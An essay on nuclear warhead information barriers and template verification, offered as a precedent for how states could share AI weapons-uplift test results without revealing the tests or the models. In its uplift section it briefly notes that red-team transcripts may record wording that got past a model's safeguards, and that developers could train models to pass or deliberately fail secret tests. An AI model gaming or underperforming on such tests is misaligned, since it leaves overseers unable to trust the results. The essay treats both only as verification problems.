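# Nuclear warhead information barriers as a precedent for sharing AI weapons-uplift test results

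## The problem of confirming a secret without seeing it

A nuclear warhead information barrier is a set of equipment and procedures that lets an inspector confirm one agreed fact about a warhead without learning its design. Since about 1990, laboratories in the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, Norway and China have built prototypes for a kind of treaty that does not exist yet, one that would limit warheads as well as the missiles and aircraft that carry them. A similar need has since appeared in artificial intelligence. Governments and companies test whether AI models help people make weapons. One government may want another to believe its result, but the test is too dangerous to share and the model is too valuable.

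Suppose a state promises to dismantle a hundred warheads and a second state sends inspectors to check. The inspectors see a row of sealed containers. Each may hold a warhead, or a dummy with some radioactive material inside while the real warhead is stored elsewhere. Dismantling a dummy doesn't reduce the arsenal, so the dismantlement counts only if the inspectors have good reason to think the object was real. They could probably settle the matter quickly if they could open the container and use their own instruments, but they would also learn a good deal about how to build a warhead.

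The *host* owns the secret object, and the *inspector* needs to be convinced but must not learn the secret. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), a paper by the two governments, describes a June 2009 exercise in which Norwegians played the host, an invented nuclear power called Torland with a bomb to dismantle, and British specialists played inspectors from an invented country without nuclear weapons. The governments deliberately reversed their real positions and used a cobalt source in place of plutonium, so that no real design could leak. In a two-sided treaty, each state plays both roles in turn, as Brotz notes in *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States.

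### Why the host cannot simply show the warhead

Inspectors can't simply look inside a warhead, partly for legal reasons. The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, in force since 1970, recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the five that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. In Article I, these five promise not "in any way to assist" any other state to make nuclear weapons. Under Article II, the treaty's other parties may not make such weapons or "seek or receive any assistance" in making them. If a Norwegian inspector got a clear look inside a British warhead, Britain could therefore be in breach of Article I and Norway in breach of Article II.

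Article VI of the same treaty commits every party to negotiate towards disarmament "under strict and effective international control". So the NPT calls for disarmament that outsiders can check, but rules out the simplest way of checking it. *NWS and NNWS* (Høibråten, 2011), a talk by the chief scientist of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, held that disarmament is the business of all member states, including those without nuclear weapons, and that any method of verifying it has to respect Articles I and II as well as the host's security.

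But the assistance clause covers only help to states without nuclear weapons, so it does not apply to an American inspector looking at a Russian warhead. The obstacle there is national secrecy, which seems just as firm. Göttsche and Kirchner (2014), in *Measurement Techniques for Warhead Authentication with Attributes*, expect states to refuse any inspection that reveals warhead design, whether or not the inspector's country has nuclear weapons. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, explain why. Details such as the ratio of explosive yield to mass, or techniques for making warheads smaller, would help another state or group build or improve a weapon sooner. They would also let an adversary model the host's weapons more precisely, and the host might then trust its own deterrent less.

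Norway and the United Kingdom found that a host's replies to separate requests, each harmless on its own, can become sensitive when an inspector combines them. They suggest that the host might agree to each request only in principle until it has seen them all.

### Counting missiles in place of warheads

For about fifty years, Washington and Moscow mostly avoided this problem. From the 1970s on, their treaties limited delivery vehicles, the missiles and bombers that carry nuclear weapons. These are large enough for satellites to watch. Warheads are far smaller and harder to track in storage or on the road, according to *Nuclear Arms Control* (2023), a review by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Limiting delivery vehicles also made military sense. A warhead cannot reach a distant city without one, so negotiators could treat the number of delivery vehicles as a fair proxy for what a state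 could strike.

New START, which the two countries signed in 2010, was the last treaty of this line. It allowed each side 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, 800 launchers and bombers in all, deployed or not, and 1,550 deployed warheads. Inspectors never examined a warhead to check the warhead limit. Each side declared its numbers twice a year, and the other could make ten visits a year to bases with deployed weapons. The visiting team gave 32 hours' notice before reaching the country and chose the base only after landing. At the base, the host handed over a list of how many warheads were on each missile, and the team picked one missile to check.

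The host had covered the warheads by then. The inspectors counted the bumps under the cover and compared the total with the list. A missile can also carry decoys or instruments, so there were sometimes more bumps than listed warheads. The host could then ask the inspectors to hold a neutron detector to the extra object and confirm that it was not nuclear. This was the only radiation measurement in the procedure. No strategic arms treaty has used a measurement to confirm that an object is a warhead.

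The proxy missed many warheads. A bomber counted as one warhead however many it could carry. Stored warheads did not count, and GAO estimated that the two countries had thousands in storage that they could load onto long-range missiles and bombers. Short-range weapons, of which Russia may have up to 2,000, did not count either. Many of Russia's short-range missiles can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, so counting the missiles would not show how many nuclear weapons there are. A treaty covering every warhead would therefore require inspecting the warheads themselves.

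New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had suspended its participation in 2023, and the United States had stopped carrying out some of its obligations in response. Guterres (2026), in *Statement by the Secretary-General*, observed that for the first time in more than half a century no binding limits applied to the two largest strategic arsenals. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026), Russia has said it will keep to the old limits for as long as the United States does, while President Trump has called for a new treaty. The same briefing notes that American officials have considered an agreement on all types of warhead, which would probably need intrusive verification. No such agreement is close. The presidents of China, Russia and the United States agreed on 19 November 2026 to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their joint statement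 included no steps towards limits on arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

### The terms of the trade

In warhead measurement, an *information barrier* takes a sensitive measurement and releases only an agreed, non-sensitive answer, usually pass or fail. The device in the Norwegian exercise showed a green light if the gamma rays from a sealed container matched the declared material and a red light if they did not, and then erased the data. Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, counts the surrounding procedures as part of the barrier along with the technology. This makes sense because, without those procedures, a visitor could bypass the device by taking measurements with a hidden detector.

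The barrier needs something to compare the measurement with. This may be an *attribute*, a declared property with an agreed threshold. Yan and Glaser's *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament* gives the example "more than 2 kg of plutonium". Or it may be a *template*, a stored measurement of an item that both sides accept as genuine. GAO describes a Sandia prototype that records the gamma rays from a known weapon and checks later objects against the recording. The item measured to make a template is the *reference item*, which many specialists call the golden warhead.

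The other two terms concern trust in the equipment, and newcomers often confuse them. *Certification* is the host's assurance that the equipment is safe to use and leaks nothing secret. The host's engineers might test, for example, whether a device gives off radio signals that could carry readings out of the room. *Authentication* is the inspector's assurance that the equipment reports accurately. To check this, an inspector might pick one device at random from a batch and take it home to dismantle. Brotz reduces both to one test, that the equipment must do what both sides agreed it would do and nothing else. Yan and Glaser also speak of authenticating the warhead. It is clearer to use the word only for equipment, because an instrument can work properly while measuring a fake warhead, and one that has been tampered with can report that a fake is real.

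### Uplift, and three ways of testing for it

The AI counterpart of the warhead is a model, and the fact in dispute is how much it helps someone who wants to make a weapon. *Uplift* is how much the model's help increases a person's ability to carry out a harmful task. If a novice fails at a task with a library and a search engine but succeeds with the model's help as well, the difference is uplift. An *uplift test* is meant to measure either uplift itself or the model's abilities that would produce it. Testers commonly use three kinds.

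The cheapest uplift test is a question set. The tester asks the model a fixed list of questions, compares the replies with an answer key and reports a score. Anyone with the same list can quickly repeat the test on another model. The score measures knowledge, but a model may know the right answers without being much use to a beginner who does not know what to ask.

In expert probing, often called red-teaming, specialists talk with the model for hours or days. They press it for help at the points where they know people get stuck, and they judge whether its advice would work. An expert can follow up on an odd reply, which a fixed list of questions cannot do, but the verdict depends on the expert's skill and patience, and a second expert may reach a different one.

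A trial with human participants comes closest to the definition of uplift. The organisers randomly divide people into two groups, give one the model and the other only ordinary resources such as the internet, and set both the same task, often a harmless stand-in for the dangerous one. The difference in the groups' performance is an estimate of the uplift. Such trials are slow and expensive, and the estimate can be rough when there are few participants.

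All three leave behind *test content*: the questions, answer keys, grading rules and transcripts. Much of it is hazardous whatever the details of the test. An answer key collects correct answers to important questions. Even the questions alone reveal something, because their writers chose the points where weapon-makers tend to fail. Grading rules for a practical task describe success and the mistakes that prevent it. Transcripts are most dangerous when the test finds that the model helps, because they then contain that help. Transcripts of expert probing may also record which wording got past the model's safeguards. The Norwegian and British warning about adding up harmless answers applies here too. A single question might come from an ordinary textbook, but several hundred selected by an expert are closer to a syllabus. If the subject is nuclear weapons, the NPT itself may also apply, since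 giving a weapons laboratory's question set to a state without nuclear weapons could well amount to assistance under Article I.

Testers would also have reason to keep the questions secret even if the content were harmless, because a developer who had seen them could train a model to answer them or to fail them, and the score would then mean very little.

### One secret or two

The AI question is whether state A, the host, can convince state B, the inspector, that "our model stays below line L on test T" without showing B the test, the transcripts or the model. L is a score the two states have agreed on beforehand, and T may be a test of any of the three kinds. The model is a large file of numbers, called weights, which cost a great deal to produce but almost nothing to copy. B has to assume that A might be lying, so A must give it evidence that doesn't depend on A's honesty.

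In a warhead inspection, only the host has a secret to protect. Both sides know the threshold because they negotiated it, and both may study the instrument. Tolk's first principle for an information barrier is that the source code of all its software must be open to inspection. In the AI case, the test serves as the instrument, but it is usually secret too. Both the model and the test then need protection, and much depends on who holds the test.

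If A wrote the test, B learns that A's model passed but hasn't read the questions, which A could have made easy. If B wrote it, B must let hazardous test material be run on a rival's model, very likely on the rival's own machines, and A must run its most valuable software on inputs it isn't allowed to see. Each state then has a secret to protect and doubts about the test, so each is partly host and partly inspector. If a third party writes the test, its contents are still secret, but the third party holds that secret. If the developer has already published the model's weights, anyone can run the model, and the test is the only secret left.

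## Checking one declared property against a threshold

The warhead laboratories had an easier problem because they had only the host's secret to protect. One of their main methods was attribute measurement. Yan and Glaser report that most development work shifted to this method in the 1990s, when the United States and Russia wanted to confirm that plutonium going to a new storage site at Mayak in Russia had come from weapons. Russia eventually decided to store the plutonium there only in unclassified forms, so nobody used the instruments for that purpose, and the prototypes remain the best evidence of how well the method works.

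### From gamma rays to a green light

Plutonium has several isotopes, forms of the element whose atoms differ in weight. Weapon designers want plutonium-239. Plutonium-240 accumulates the longer fuel stays in a reactor, and it emits neutrons that make a weapon harder to design. A low ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 therefore suggests that the material was made for weapons.

Both isotopes emit gamma rays at fixed energies. The usual detector is a crystal of very pure germanium, in which each gamma ray produces an electrical pulse whose size depends on the energy the ray deposits. The electronics sort the pulses by size and count them to produce a spectrum, a graph with a peak at each energy where many gamma rays arrived. The positions of the peaks identify the isotopes, and the number of counts in each peak depends on how much of the isotope is there.

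To find the ratio, Göttsche and Kirchner prefer a narrow part of the spectrum near 640 keV (kiloelectronvolts, a unit of energy). Plutonium-239 has gamma lines at 640.0 and 645.9 keV, and plutonium-240 has one at 642.4 keV. In older plutonium there is also a line at 641.5 keV from americium-241, which forms as another plutonium isotope decays. These peaks overlap even in a good detector, so the software has to work out how many counts belong to each. Call the counts in a peak C, the isotope's decay rate λ, and the share of its decays that produce that gamma ray b. The ratio of atoms is then:

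Pu-240 / Pu-239 = (C₂₄₀ / C₂₃₉) × (λ₂₃₉ × b₂₃₉) / (λ₂₄₀ × b₂₄₀)

Physicists have measured λ and b for each isotope, so the instrument only has to supply the counts. The lines are so close in energy that the container absorbs them almost equally and the detector is almost equally sensitive to them. These effects nearly cancel, so the inspector doesn't need to know the object's shape.

Plutonium also has useful lines at lower energies, but thin shielding hides them. At 150 keV, 0.3 mm of lead stops half the gamma rays, while at 600 keV it takes 5.2 mm. Plutonium metal also absorbs the higher-energy gamma rays, and 2.4 mm of it stops half of them, so the detector mostly measures gamma rays from the outer few millimetres. The calculated ratio describes the whole object only if the plutonium is uniform throughout.

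Göttsche and Kirchner show the spectrum of a 12.5-gram sample that was 95.4% plutonium-239 and 4.5% plutonium-240, a 240-to-239 ratio of about 0.047. An instrument with a threshold of 0.1 would show a green light for this sample. *The Attribute Measurement Technique*, a joint American and Russian paper by MacArthur, Langner and colleagues, describes the parts that do this. A threshold analyser inside the information barrier turns each measured value into a yes or a no. That answer then passes through a "data barrier", circuitry that lets only unclassified signals reach the lamps, while the spectrum and the calculated ratio stay inside.

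A host that would refuse to show the spectrum may well accept this check. Norway and the United Kingdom note that a state may treat the exact isotopic composition of its warhead plutonium as sensitive. The exact figures could help a rival work out how the host produces its plutonium or how pure its designs need it to be. With a threshold of 0.1, the light is green whether the true ratio is 0.03 or 0.08, so the inspector learns only that the plutonium is roughly the kind one would expect in a weapon.

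Measuring mass takes a separate instrument, because few gamma rays escape from inside a thick piece of metal. Neutrons escape more easily. A gram of plutonium-240 emits about 1,020 neutrons a second as its atoms split spontaneously, in bursts that average just over two neutrons. Some of these neutrons split other atoms and produce more, and any plutonium oxide adds single neutrons. A neutron multiplicity counter records how often neutrons arrive alone, in pairs and in threes. The software can use these three rates to solve for three unknowns: the spontaneous splitting, the extra splitting it causes, and the neutrons from oxide.

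The neutron count gives the mass of plutonium-240, and the isotope ratio converts it into the total plutonium mass. A hundred grams of plutonium-240 means 2 kg of plutonium if the isotope makes up 5% of the material, but 1 kg if it makes up 10%. The storage container can also affect the neutron count. In a simulation by Göttsche and Kirchner, one type of container raised it by 33% because its lining slowed the neutrons and made them easier to detect.

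### American, Russian and Chinese prototypes

Sandia left the neutron counter out of its Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS), completed in 1999, so that inspectors could carry the system. *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) and Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS)* (Seager, 2007) describes a battery-powered unit with one germanium detector and a display that shows "yes", "no" or "failure". The unit checks the plutonium's mass and isotope ratio, and its designers meant it to work on complete weapons. Sandia tested it at Pantex, the Texas plant where the United States assembles and dismantles warheads.

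Making TRADS portable made its mass estimates much less accurate. It calculates how much plutonium would produce the observed gamma rays if the metal absorbed none of them, which gives a minimum. Göttsche and Kirchner report an estimate of 290 grams for a solid ball containing 2,230 grams of plutonium-239. Seager accepts that the threshold may have to be set well below the true mass. At such a threshold, a genuine warhead will pass, but so will a much smaller piece of plutonium.

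In August 2000 American scientists showed a larger system to a Russian delegation at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory in New Mexico. It tested six attributes:

- plutonium was present;
- the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1;
- there were more than 500 grams of plutonium;
- the plutonium dated from before 1997;
- it was not an oxide;
- it was roughly symmetrical, meaning that no bank of neutron detectors around it differed from the average by more than 15%.

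The Americans first measured two unclassified plutonium sources with the data on view. They then closed the barrier and measured a real weapon component, and Yan and Glaser report that it passed on all six attributes. The Russians could not see the data behind the green lights that indicated a pass, but they chose one of the unclassified sources to be measured again with the barrier closed. Its results matched the earlier ones, which was some evidence that closing the barrier had not changed how the system worked. MacArthur (2000) explains in *Information Barriers* that an open mode is needed because a barrier that always stays shut is difficult to authenticate.

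Russia built the next major system, AVNG (Attribute Verification with Neutrons and Gamma Rays). It came out of the Trilateral Initiative, which the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency ran from 1996 to 2002. Smith and MacArthur (2019) report in *AVNG* that all three contributed to the initial design, the United States paid for the final system, and the Russian weapons laboratory VNIIEF built it in the closed city of Sarov. American designers had put their equipment in shielded metal boxes, but the Russians built what was essentially a shielded room. The work was unfinished when the initiative ended, and the United States and Russia completed it under a separate agreement.

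AVNG has three lights, which show whether plutonium is present, whether its mass is above 2 kg and whether its ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1. Kondratov, Livke and colleagues describe three days of trials before Russian and American observers in June 2009 in *AVNG System Demonstration*. VNIIEF had several plutonium items of certified mass and composition for testing AVNG. The table gives the correct result for each light for the three items that the operators measured.

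| Test item | Plutonium present | Ratio below 0.1 | Mass above 2 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg, ratio 0.07 | green | green | red |
| 3.5 kg, ratio 0.07 | green | green | green |
| 1 kg, ratio 0.25 | green | red | red |

AVNG showed the correct lights every time. It also responded correctly to an "imitator" that contained californium and europium, which together emit neutrons and a wide range of gamma rays, but not plutonium's gamma rays.

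These were all fairly easy cases, with masses and ratios well clear of the thresholds. A fourth certified item, with a mass of 2 kg and a ratio of 0.10, was exactly on both thresholds, but it does not appear in the account of the three days. According to *Testing the AVNG*, the laboratories had tested the thresholds with plutonium reference items before the observers came. The demonstration itself is good evidence that AVNG could separate clear cases, but weak evidence about close ones.

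AVNG allowed open mode only if it detected a groove in the container, which marked the contents as unclassified. Operators could then connect a monitor and display the full data. On the third day they measured the 1 kg item with the ratio of 0.25 in this mode. They then filled in the groove, removed the monitor, shut the doors, armed the alarms and measured the item again in secure mode, where they could see only the lights. MacArthur and colleagues point out that such a comparison builds confidence only if the measurements are the same in both modes. They therefore rule out any signal to the detectors that indicates which mode the system is in, because a dishonest designer could use it to make the instrument accurate for test items and inaccurate for warheads.

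The American observers never entered the room. They sat in a conference room in an open area, where they followed the work by telephone in the mornings and watched the video in the afternoons. To check the video was new, they handed over an unpredictable object each day, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for it in the recording. They also asked the operators to wave at the camera at a particular moment, and once chose which plutonium item came next. These precautions made it very unlikely that the video was an old recording, but the observers still saw only what the camera showed.

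The operators also tested AVNG's defences. They opened the door to the electronics in secure mode, opened the neutron counter during a measurement, pressed the emergency stop and cut the power. Each time, the computers shut down in a controlled way and switched the system off. The host needs this controlled shutdown because a fault that left classified data on a screen would defeat the barrier's purpose.

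China finished a comparable system in 2011. Yan and Glaser describe it as similar in function to the Los Alamos system, with the same number of plutonium attributes. Yan had a post at the Chinese institute that built it. Its designers added a gamma-ray symmetry check and equipment that adjusts automatically to the object under test.

A warhead may also contain uranium, which none of the systems described so far can check well. The main gamma ray of uranium-235 has an energy of only 185.7 keV, so a container or the warhead itself can absorb most of this radiation. Uranium also emits very few neutrons, so an inspector would have to fire neutrons at the object and measure the response. But the response depends partly on the object's shape, which the host will not disclose. Göttsche and Kirchner judged in 2014 that reliable methods for measuring uranium attributes were at an early stage.

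### The British and Norwegian instrument

Britain and Norway had to design their instrument without discussing a real weapon. The UK government's *UK arms control verification programme* traces the project to a meeting in early 2007 of Norwegian laboratories, British defence officials and weapons scientists, and VERTIC, a London organisation that works on treaty verification. The participants concluded that they could cooperate using only unclassified information. At first they used cobalt-60 and sodium-22 in place of plutonium, in the laboratory and in the mock bomb for their access exercises. These sources let them work on the electronics and the procedures, but they still had to solve the problem of plutonium's overlapping peaks.

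In autumn 2012, the partners measured plutonium samples at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, in the presence of inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear agency. Each sample weighed hundreds of grams, and the isotope ratios varied between samples. The team then modified the device to make its results more accurate, and in 2014 it tested the improved analysis on internationally recognised plutonium standards.

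The finished prototype is light, runs on batteries and uses ordinary commercial components. It checks that plutonium is present and that the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 is above an agreed threshold. This ratio is the inverse of the one AVNG uses, so "below 0.1" on AVNG corresponds to "above 10" on the prototype. The prototype does not check mass, so a sample of a few hundred grams, like those at Dounreay, can pass if its isotope ratio is above the threshold.

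The team wrote the analysis software in two programming languages, using the same mathematics, to find out which version would be easier to authenticate. The Ada version is fairly easy to read, but anyone checking it also has to trust the compiler, a large program that translates it into machine instructions. The assembly version corresponds closely to those instructions, so there is much less translation to trust, but reading it is much more tedious. The newer circuit in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) is fully analog, so there is no software to check at any stage. It works with neutron beams, though the paper suggests adapting part of it for gamma-ray measurements.

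Norway and the United Kingdom call their instrument "a research tool" and give no date by which it might be ready for real inspections. In their 2015 paper, they say they used the plutonium results to evaluate how often the device would wrongly pass or fail an item in the laboratory, but they give no figures. Without those figures, an outsider can't judge how much to trust a single green light.

Later analyses found problems with the method but did not show that it fails. Göttsche and Kirchner describe the code's results as rather satisfactory, with some bias. Reistad, Syed and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating the method of UK*, re-examined the plutonium data from the device's development. In preliminary results, they found some discrepancies in how the algorithm fits the peaks, and they thought its designers had paid too little attention to background radiation. They also examined whether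 other radioactive sources could spoil the result, which matters because the host controls what is in the room and may be dishonest.

In *Testing And Verifying Information Barrier Methodology On Spent Fuel Assemblies*, Syed, Hustveit and colleagues (2021) tried the algorithm on used reactor fuel, where other radioactive substances make the plutonium peaks harder to isolate. The results agreed well with those of FRAM, an established program for the same task, apart from some discrepancies caused partly by the other substances. Both teams included people from Norwegian institutes that had taken part in the original project. Their criticism is informed, and their stake in the device makes it more believable, but it does not replace a test by outsiders.

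### How often the light is wrong

Every measurement has some error, so an object near the threshold will sometimes get the wrong light. Suppose the threshold is a plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 ratio of 0.10, and the instrument's errors follow the usual bell curve with a standard error of 0.006, so that about two-thirds of readings fall within 0.006 of the true value. A genuine item at 0.09 fails when its reading is too high by more than 0.01, or 1.67 standard errors, which happens about 5% of the time. A false item at 0.11 also passes about 5% of the time, because it needs an equally large error in the other direction.

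The table shows the chance of a green light for items at several true ratios, with this instrument and with two changes to it.

| True ratio | Threshold 0.100, error 0.006 | Threshold 0.095, error 0.006 | Threshold 0.100, error 0.003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 99.96% | 99.4% | over 99.99% |
| 0.09 | 95% | 80% | 99.96% |
| 0.10 | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| 0.11 | 5% | 0.6% | 0.04% |

A stricter threshold cuts the false passes at 0.11 from 5% to 0.6%, but it also fails one in five genuine items at 0.09. The two sides will probably disagree about which mistake is worse, because an inspector fears crediting the host with giving up a warhead it has kept, while an honest host fears being accused of cheating. Halving the measurement error helps both sides. If the error comes only from the limited number of gamma rays counted, measuring for four times as long will halve it.

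Counting for longer makes the average more precise but does not remove bias, an error that pushes every reading the same way. If the instrument reads 0.005 too high, a genuine item at 0.09 fails 20% of the time instead of 5%. The bias in the British and Norwegian code therefore deserves attention even if it is small.

A 5% failure rate also becomes a problem over many inspections. If a host presents a hundred genuine warheads at 0.09, about five will fail on average, and the chance that at least one fails is over 99%. The treaty therefore needs a rule for red lights that doesn't treat each one as proof of cheating. The parties might allow a second measurement and accept the item if it passes either time. If the errors in the two measurements are independent, only about 0.2% of the genuine items would fail, but the false item at 0.11 would pass about 9% of the time.

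An instrument's chance of error depends on how far an object's true ratio is from the threshold, so no single error rate holds for every object. Testers know the true ratio in the laboratory, but inspectors don't, because the barrier exists to hide it. Norway and the United Kingdom said the problem they still had to solve was how to interpret a result from an unknown item outside the laboratory. The same difficulty would arise if a host reported an AI model's score only as above or below line L.

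### Too broad or too narrow

A perfectly accurate instrument could still pass something that isn't a warhead. At Sarov, the 3.5 kg test item turned all three of AVNG's lights green. The readings were correct, since the item contained more than 2 kg of plutonium with a low enough ratio, but it was a laboratory source. A state that makes nuclear weapons has the right kind of plutonium and could pass the same test by putting enough of it in a container.

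To make such a fake, the host has to give up real weapons material. Yan and Glaser want attributes that make cheating difficult and costly, and a high mass threshold helps with that. The 500-gram threshold at Los Alamos was safe for the host because the United States had already disclosed that every plutonium-bearing core in its weapons contains at least that much. But it has also disclosed that 4 kg could, hypothetically, be enough for one nuclear explosive, so the plutonium for one weapon could make seven objects that each pass the mass test. Göttsche and Kirchner warn that an attribute becomes pointless when the threshold is too far from the true value.

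Moving the threshold closer to the true value reveals more about the design. If the parties replaced "more than 2 kg" with a window 100 grams wide, an inspector who saw a green light would know the warhead's plutonium mass to within 100 grams. A tight enough symmetry test would begin to reveal the shape of the core, and a series of tests at different thresholds would narrow down any value that a single test hides. Checking more attributes makes a fake harder to build, but each new one releases another fact and needs the host's consent.

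Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) concluded in a 2000 study that radiation measurements alone were unlikely to be robust enough to authenticate warheads under a global treaty. Quantitative results become less accurate as designs grow more complex, and such a treaty would cover many designs that their owners might not fully describe. AWE thought the measurements could play a supporting role alongside other technical evidence and administrative records. *Uniqueness, Reproducibility and Discrimination of Nuclear Warhead Gamma Signatures* (2024) still treats it as an open question whether a hoax object could imitate a warhead's radiation.

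Attributes of this kind also cannot identify a warhead's type, as Yan and Glaser point out. A state required by treaty to dismantle a hundred modern warheads could present a hundred obsolete ones instead, and every light could correctly turn green.

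## Comparing an item with a trusted reference

A template is a stored measurement of an item that both sides accept as genuine. It records the item's radiation signature, the pattern of gamma rays or neutrons that reaches the detector. This pattern depends on the weapon's isotopes, the thickness of the materials around them and the arrangement of the parts, so different types of weapon usually have different signatures. Inspectors could therefore use a template to catch a host that presented obsolete warheads as modern ones.

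With this method the two sides don't have to negotiate a mass or an isotope ratio, because the instrument compares signatures without calculating either one. But they do have to keep a secret record, the template, for as long as the inspections last, whereas an attribute instrument can erase its data after every item. Throughout that time, the host must not be able to alter the template and the inspector must not be able to read it.

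### How TRIS makes and checks a template

Sandia developed the Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS) between 1999 and 2001. *Trusted Radiation Identification System*, by Seager, Mitchell and colleagues, describes a design with a detector made of sodium iodide, a crystal that flashes when it absorbs a gamma ray. Sodium iodide blurs the spectrum far more than germanium does, so the plutonium lines near 640 keV merge into one hump. TRIS doesn't need to separate them, because it compares only the general shape and strength of the spectrum.

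The operator first measures the background radiation. Welding rods containing thorium are built into the detector and add peaks at 239 and 2,614 keV, which the software uses to correct its energy scale. The operator then measures the reference item. The software sorts the counts into 17 broad energy groups and subtracts the background. The template consists of the resulting 17 numbers and their uncertainties.

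Two identical small computers share a welded steel case, with a steel plate between them. Engineers call the one that handles secrets "red" and the other "black". The red computer collects the spectrum and compares it with the template, while the black one runs the keypad and display. When the operator presses a key, the black computer sends the red one a whole number that stands for a function, such as starting a measurement. The red computer sends back another number, and the black one displays the fixed message assigned to that number. The spectrum has no route to the display, so a single fault should not release it. The only other data that cross the plate are the cryptographic keys and check values described below, which cross before the red computer has read anything secret.

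A digital signature protects the template between inspections. The host and the inspector each supply a secret random number, called a seed, on a memory chip. The red computer combines the seeds into a private key and uses it to sign the template. It also calculates a public key, which anyone can use to check the signature but not to create one. The private key disappears when the power goes off. Neither side can work it out from its own seed, so the host can't sign a substitute template alone. At each later inspection, the red computer checks the signature before it uses the template.

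The host could alter the program that checks the signature, so TRIS also lets the inspector test the firmware, the software stored permanently in the machine. The inspector types in a number, and each computer combines it with its stored program to produce a short value called a keyed hash. Almost any change to the program would change this value, so the inspector compares it with the one that the same number produced on an identical machine known to have the correct firmware. The inspector should use a new number each time, because altered firmware could otherwise display a correct value saved from an earlier inspection.

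The decision to accept or reject an item depends on a statistic called the reduced chi-square:

χ² = (1/n) × Σ (Nᵢ − Tᵢ)² / σᵢ²

Here N is the count in each energy group for the item under test, T is the corresponding count in the template, σ is the standard error of the difference, and n is the number of independent comparisons, which here equals the number of groups. If the item is genuine, its count in a typical group differs from the template's by about one standard error, so the statistic is close to 1. TRIS accepts the item if the statistic is below 4.

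Suppose four of the 17 groups are off by five standard errors and the other 13 by one. The squares add up to 4 × 25 + 13 = 113, and dividing by 17 gives about 6.6, so TRIS rejects the item. If only one group is off by five standard errors, the result is 41 / 17, or about 2.4, and the item passes. Chance alone would almost never produce an error that large in a single group, but averaging it with the other 16 groups hides it.

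In practice TRIS compares fewer groups. In Seager's 2007 list, two of the 17 energy intervals count as one group and the software ignores two others, which leaves 14. One of the ignored intervals is too sensitive to calibration errors, and the other contains radiation from a uranium isotope whose amount varies from one piece of plutonium to another. With 14 groups the two results above become 7.9 and 2.7, but the verdicts stay the same.

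The standard errors also include an allowance for differences between genuine warheads. It is 1% for the groups with the main plutonium-239 and uranium-235 peaks, but 20% for the group with americium-241, which builds up as plutonium ages. A 10% difference in a plutonium group is therefore about ten standard errors, enough alone to fail the item, while the same difference in the americium group hardly affects the result. Without such allowances, an old warhead might not match a newer one of the same type. However, a larger allowance also makes cheating harder to detect in that group.

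*Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System*, by Merkle, Weber and colleagues, describes two gaps in the first TRIS's defences. The unit that sorts the detector's pulses sat outside the protected case, where a host might have been able to change the readings before they reached the red computer. One programmable chip also held data that the keyed hash did not cover. Sandia fixed both problems in the next version. The latest version, described in *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)* by Hamel, Hammon and colleagues (2024), puts the red and black computers in separate sealed cases and positions the circuit boards so that inspectors can X-ray them more easily.

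### Tests on real weapons

TRIS grew out of a method that the United States already used on its own weapons. In 1994, staff at Pantex began using an earlier Sandia instrument to confirm which type of plutonium core was in each storage container. The National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) reports that Russia has used gamma-ray templates at home for decades, under the name "radiation passports". This long use is good evidence that the measurements work, but weaker evidence that the method would work under a treaty, because a state checking its own stores has no reason to fake the reference item and doesn't need to hide the results from the inspecting side.

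In 1997 Sandia demonstrated a version for arms control at Los Alamos and Pantex. Seager and colleagues say the demonstration showed that template matching could be reliable without revealing classified information. But the system ran on a laptop, which is hard to inspect, and it had no features to reveal tampering.

Later tests at Pantex produced numbers for TRIS itself. The table shows some of the chi-square results that the National Research Council published for five weapon types, which it identified only by letter.

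| Object measured | Template A | Template B | Template C | Template D | Template E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon A | 0.8 | 92 | 32 | 7.7 | 42 |
| Weapon B | 496 | 0.8 | 140 | 336 | 491 |
| Weapon C | 63 | 43 | 0.9 | 34 | 128 |
| Weapon D | 11 | 102 | 26 | 0.6 | 46 |
| Weapon E | 55 | 174 | 86 | 31 | 1.0 |
| Second stage of weapon E, alone | 27 | 156 | 77 | 22 | 6.4 |

Every weapon matched its own template with a score of 1.0 or less. The lowest score for a weapon compared with the wrong template was 7.7, so a limit of 4 separated the matches from the mismatches. The second stage of weapon E, the sealed part that supplies most of a strategic weapon's energy, came closest to passing falsely. Measured on its own, it scored 6.4 against the template for the whole weapon.

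None of these objects was a fake designed to fool TRIS, and the published results cover three examples of weapon A but only one of each of the others. In *Template Measurement Approach*, a Sandia talk for Chinese specialists, Tewell (2014) noted that finding out how tight the limit could be would take many similar and dissimilar items. TRIS also failed to distinguish some components of very similar design. The National Research Council thought this didn't matter for arms control, which seems right unless a treaty limits one variant and not the other.

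Tewell added that telling individual weapons of the same type apart had proved very difficult. A host could therefore present one genuine warhead several times and pass each time. To prevent this, inspectors would need to tag and seal the containers.

TRIS relies on radiation that the weapon emits on its own. This works for American uranium because it contains traces of uranium-232, left over from reactor fuel, whose decay produces a very penetrating gamma ray. The National Research Council believed that other states' weapons uranium had similar traces. A weapon made with cleaner uranium and no plutonium might emit too little radiation for a useful template.

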